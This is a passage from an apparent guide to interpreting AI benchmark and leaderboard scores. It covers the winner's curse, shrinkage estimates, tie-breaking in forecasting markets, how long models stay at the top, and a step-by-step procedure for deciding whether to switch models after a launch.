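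Real differences between the models reduce the excess. If three models are one σ apart, the top scorer is the best model 73% of the time, and its score is 0.54σ too high on average. If they are two σ apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21σ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports these figures and fixes an error in the original simulation. The 2006 paper had put the average excess at only 0.22σ for models one σ apart.

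Shared errors also reduce the excess, because they don't help any one model win. When the errors of each pair of models have correlation ρ, the excess in the table is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the top scorer among five equally able models scores about 1.7 points too high instead of 3.5.

### Why a one-point lead settles little

Suppose two models have the same prior, τ is 4 and their errors are independent. The probability that the higher-scoring model is really better is:

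| Lead | If σ is 3 | If σ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 57% | 75% |
| 3 points | 71% | 98% |
| 5 points | 83% | More than 99% |
| 10 points | 97% | More than 99% |

When σ is 3, a model with a one-point lead is only slightly more likely than not to stay ahead. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point when version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index came out. The top two models on Epoch AI's index were even closer in August, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0. Epoch AI gave each score a 95% interval about 11 or 12 points wide.

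The leader's chances fall further when there are more than two contenders. When Xu and colleagues resampled the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the two systems that had tied for first ranked first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-place system ranked first in 26.4%. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the uncertainty because each sample contained only 268 tasks, compared with 500 in the full benchmark. Still, they could not separate the top 13 of the 173 systems. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks they studied, the leading group contained more than one model.

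Putting models in groups is therefore usually better than naming a winner. A buyer can then choose within the leading group by price, speed or trial results.

### When to leave a score alone or raise it

If a technical fault lowered a score, the evaluator should rerun the test. When this isn't possible, a reader can make a rough correction. Suppose a model scored 54%, but 10% of its requests failed for reasons unrelated to their difficulty and the evaluator marked them wrong. Without those failures, the model would have scored about 54 / 0.9, or 60%. Shrinkage should start from 60%, because the failures could only lower the score.

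A saturated index can also hide a large improvement, and subtracting a discount would then make the underestimate worse. To avoid noisy results, Epoch AI calculates a score for a subject such as mathematics only if the model got between 5% and 95% on at least two of that subject's benchmarks. A reader who has only a score of 98% should look for a harder test.

Buyers also should not discount a model's score because the model is weak at something they don't need. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its general index despite being very capable in their own field. A buyer who relies on a skill with little weight in the index should recalculate the total with weights that match their work, even if this raises the model's score.

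### Counting the same bias twice

Shrinkage already corrects for the winner's curse, so forecasters should not subtract a separate correction for it. If five models have a prior mean of 50, a τ of 4 and a σ of 3, the highest score will average about 55.8, and the model that achieves it will have an average true ability of about 53.7. The shrinkage formula also turns 55.8 into 53.7. Subtracting another 1.16σ would lower the estimate to 50.2, which is almost the same as the prior mean.

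An analyst can make the same mistake with the group bias. Calculating it only from models that came first at launch mixes the group's bias with the winners' luck, so the average has to include all the group's launches. A group's bias can also inflate σ. If launch scores are 2 points too high and otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 3, their typical error is √(3² + 2²), or 3.6. Using 3.6 for σ and also subtracting the 2 points would count the bias twice, lowering the estimate from 52.6 to 52.2.

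Labels can also overlap. If a model is Chinese, open-weight and inexpensive, a separate deduction for each label would probably correct for the same weakness three times. Composite indices that include private tests or independent results may already account for part of the problem, in which case a deduction estimated from public benchmarks would be too large.

### Writing a forecast question that stays answerable

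Revisions to the Artificial Analysis index lowered Astra's score from 61 on 3 September 2026 to 53 six days later, so the answer to a forecasting question about whether Astra would score above 60 changed from yes to no. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's index changed even more, from 2.7 to 150, because Epoch rescaled the index.

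A question should therefore name the index and version, the model or group of models, the reasoning effort, the source and the exact time. It also needs a rule for revisions. For example:

> Will Artificial Analysis's website list any OpenAI model, at any reasoning effort, with a score of at least 60 on version 5 of its Intelligence Index at noon UTC on 31 March 2027? If Artificial Analysis has replaced version 5, the last score it published on that version counts.

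Existing questions leave more to judgement. One example is *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money. The question will use the scores Epoch AI reports on 31 December. If Epoch changes what the scores mean, the person who settles the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. They may also lower a score because of contamination, exclude a run that cost more than human experts would have, or include a 2026 model that Epoch tests after the deadline. Forecasters therefore have to predict some of these decisions in addition to AI progress.

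At one point, traders on Manifold gave 170–175, the range they thought most likely, a 29% chance and all higher scores combined a 33% chance. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page that compares that model with others, now lists a best score of 173. That is within the 170–175 range, but a two-point revision or one more strong release could move the answer into the next range.

When a forecasting question relies on arena votes, its rules on style adjustment and ties can affect the outcome. Struct's *Will Amazon have the best AI model at the end of December* lists a market that will use Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern time on 31 December 2026, without the adjustment for style. Arena's default ranking includes that adjustment, so the market's winner could differ from the model that most visitors see in first place. If models share a rank, the one with the higher score wins, and alphabetical order settles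 any remaining tie. In a similar question, Manifold (2025) treated organisations that tied for first as joint winners. Google and OpenAI were tied when that question opened, so the rule for ties could have decided the outcome.

The Amazon market had only 23 traders and $812 in bets, so its price was not good evidence. A model released in December might also miss the deadline because Arena has to collect votes before ranking it. GPT-5.6 Sol took about three weeks to appear in the text ranking.

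### Forecasting an index or forecasting usefulness

A forecast of an index should include whatever inflates the index. If developers tune their models to its tests, they will probably keep doing so, and a forecaster who subtracts the effect of tuning will predict scores that are too low. In the worked example, the estimate of 53.8 is the forecast for a retest on an index with the same bias, because it removes only luck. The estimate of 52.6 also removes the group bias and is a better guide to similar work outside the test.

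Luck also affects the answer when a question asks for the highest score. A model that has already scored 56 has set a record of 56, whatever its true ability. If ten equally able models are still to come, their best score should exceed their ability by about 1.54σ, so the forecaster has to add this excess, the winner's curse, to the prediction.

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, shows how different the two kinds of forecast can be. It asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median answers with the results:

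| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

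The forecasters did fairly well on most benchmarks but expected only about half the actual revenue. They started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI estimates that applying many of their growth rates to the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given at most $19.2 billion. Revenue depends on prices and marketing as well as usefulness, but customers spent far more than one would have expected from the benchmark forecasts alone.

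The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right about the score, but reviewers later found fatal errors in 42% of the problems. The 40.7% figure was therefore much too low as an estimate of the share of sound problems AI could solve.

Forecasts of practical achievements avoid this difficulty but are harder to settle. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Its author first decided that the prediction had clearly failed, then found the case more ambiguous. Forecasters need to specify in advance which journals count, how much human help is allowed, and whether the journal must have accepted the paper.

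### Discounting levels and trends

A constant bias changes the level of a trend but not its slope. Suppose the best score on an index goes from 50 to 54 to 58 at six-month intervals, and every score is 2 points too high. The corrected scores are 48, 52 and 56, and both series rise by 8 points a year. But the correction delays when the best model is forecast to reach a given level. At this rate, the original series reaches 60 three months after the last score, and the corrected series reaches it after six.

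A growing upward bias makes progress look faster than it was. If scores were 1 point too high at the start of the year and 3 points too high at the end, a measured gain of 8 points reflects true progress of 6. More competition can have the same effect. When the number of equally able contenders rises from five to ten, the average amount by which the top score exceeds true ability grows from 1.16σ to 1.54σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the random error in each score. With a σ of 3 points, the record would rise by about 1.1 points without any improvement in the models.

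A trend through many releases usually needs less shrinkage than a single score because the errors partly cancel out. Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon looked much too conservative within two months, which shows the risk of being too cautious about a strong trend. But a single surprising result at the end of a series still needs the ordinary discount.

The shape of a trend also depends on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that Epoch AI's index assumes the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark. A different curve would change the distances between models, but rarely their order. The index is therefore weaker evidence of whether progress has sped up than of which of two clearly separated models is better.

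### Waiting or acting

Waiting for a later consensus reduces the risk of choosing badly, but the leading model may change in the meantime. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for a year, which was unusual. Epoch counted 17 later leaders up to June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. GPT-5 led for 61 days, and only OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini led for more than 90.

Epoch counted any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the confidence intervals overlapped, so a stricter rule would have produced longer leads. But releases have not become less frequent since then. Artificial Analysis noted in November that Google had released four models in seven weeks. A buyer who waits three months for opinion on a model to settle may be judging a model its developer has already replaced.

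Buying a model can be a sound decision even if the model later falls down the ranking. GPT-5 ranked first of 136 models on Epoch's index at its release and later 71st of 242, but a company that found it good enough for a job in August 2025 could have kept using it for that job.

The decision depends mostly on the cost of switching. Suppose a company expects to know after four weeks whether a new model is better. If the model is better, it saves $1,000 a week, and if it is worse, it costs an extra $1,000 a week. Moving to it costs $3,000, and so does moving back. The company could switch now and go back if necessary, or wait four weeks and switch only if the model proves better. If *p* is the probability that the new model is better, the advantage of switching now is:

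4 × $1,000 × (2p − 1) − $6,000 × (1 − p)

The result is positive when *p* is above about 71%. With a σ of 3, a one-point lead is too small to justify switching at once, a three-point lead roughly breaks even, and a five-point lead is enough. If changing models takes only a new setting and costs $100 each way, the company should switch whenever *p* is above about 51%. It should wait longer if a mistake could harm patients or expose private data, since the weekly saving would not make up for that.

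Sometimes a good prediction of the later assessment is available at launch. Arena now publishes ratings called AutoEval for new models. It trains an AI model on millions of past votes, then uses that model to compare the new model's answers with those of other models. In a test on models released after April 2026, the rank correlation between AutoEval ratings and later ratings from human votes was above 0.98. When two models were over 10 rating points apart, AutoEval picked the better one more than 90% of the time. Even with human votes, Arena couldn't separate models within 5 points of each other.

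These figures come from Arena itself, and a high rank correlation is easier to get when the group includes both strong and weak models. AutoEval also reflects the tastes of Arena's voters, so a buyer can use it to predict what voters will probably prefer, but not whether they will be right. For a buyer who has already used the AutoEval rating, the arena rating a month later is mostly a check on it and adds little new evidence about the model's ability.

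### A procedure for the first 90 days

Before the launch, a forecaster should write down the prior, τ, σ and any group bias, and choose the rivals and tasks for a blind trial. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the project's staff found it useful to record their 2025 forecasts in advance and compare them with what happened.

On launch day:

- Save a dated copy of the score with its settings, the index version and the rivals' scores.
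- Correct any known technical fault, then calculate the estimate and its 95% interval.
- Put models with no clear difference in the same group.
- Switch now only if the likely benefit exceeds the cost of reversing the decision. Otherwise, start a small trial.

On day 7:

- Check whether the evaluator has revised the index or rerun the model. Replace the old score with the corrected one instead of averaging them, but keep both on file.
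- Run the blind trial with the settings that staff will use.
- Add an independent second index if there is one, using the launch-day estimate as the new prior. In the worked example, the estimate was 53.8 with a standard error of 2.4. A second score of 52, on the same scale and with a σ of 3, has a weight of 2.4² / (2.4² + 3²), or 0.39. It lowers the estimate to 53.1 and the standard error to 1.9.

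On day 30:

- Look up the arena rating. Use it only if it has at least 1,000 votes behind it and no "preliminary" label.
- Check private tests for the skills that matter, and see whether hosting companies have fixed early faults.
- Repeat the blind trial with new tasks, then keep, extend or cancel the switch.
- If a successor has come out, begin again with the successor and use the current estimate to set its prior.

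On day 90:

- Calculate the launch gap against the original rivals, even if the model is no longer for sale.
- Settle any forecasts under the rules written at the start.
- Add the launch to the record and recalculate τ, σ and the group bias for the next one.
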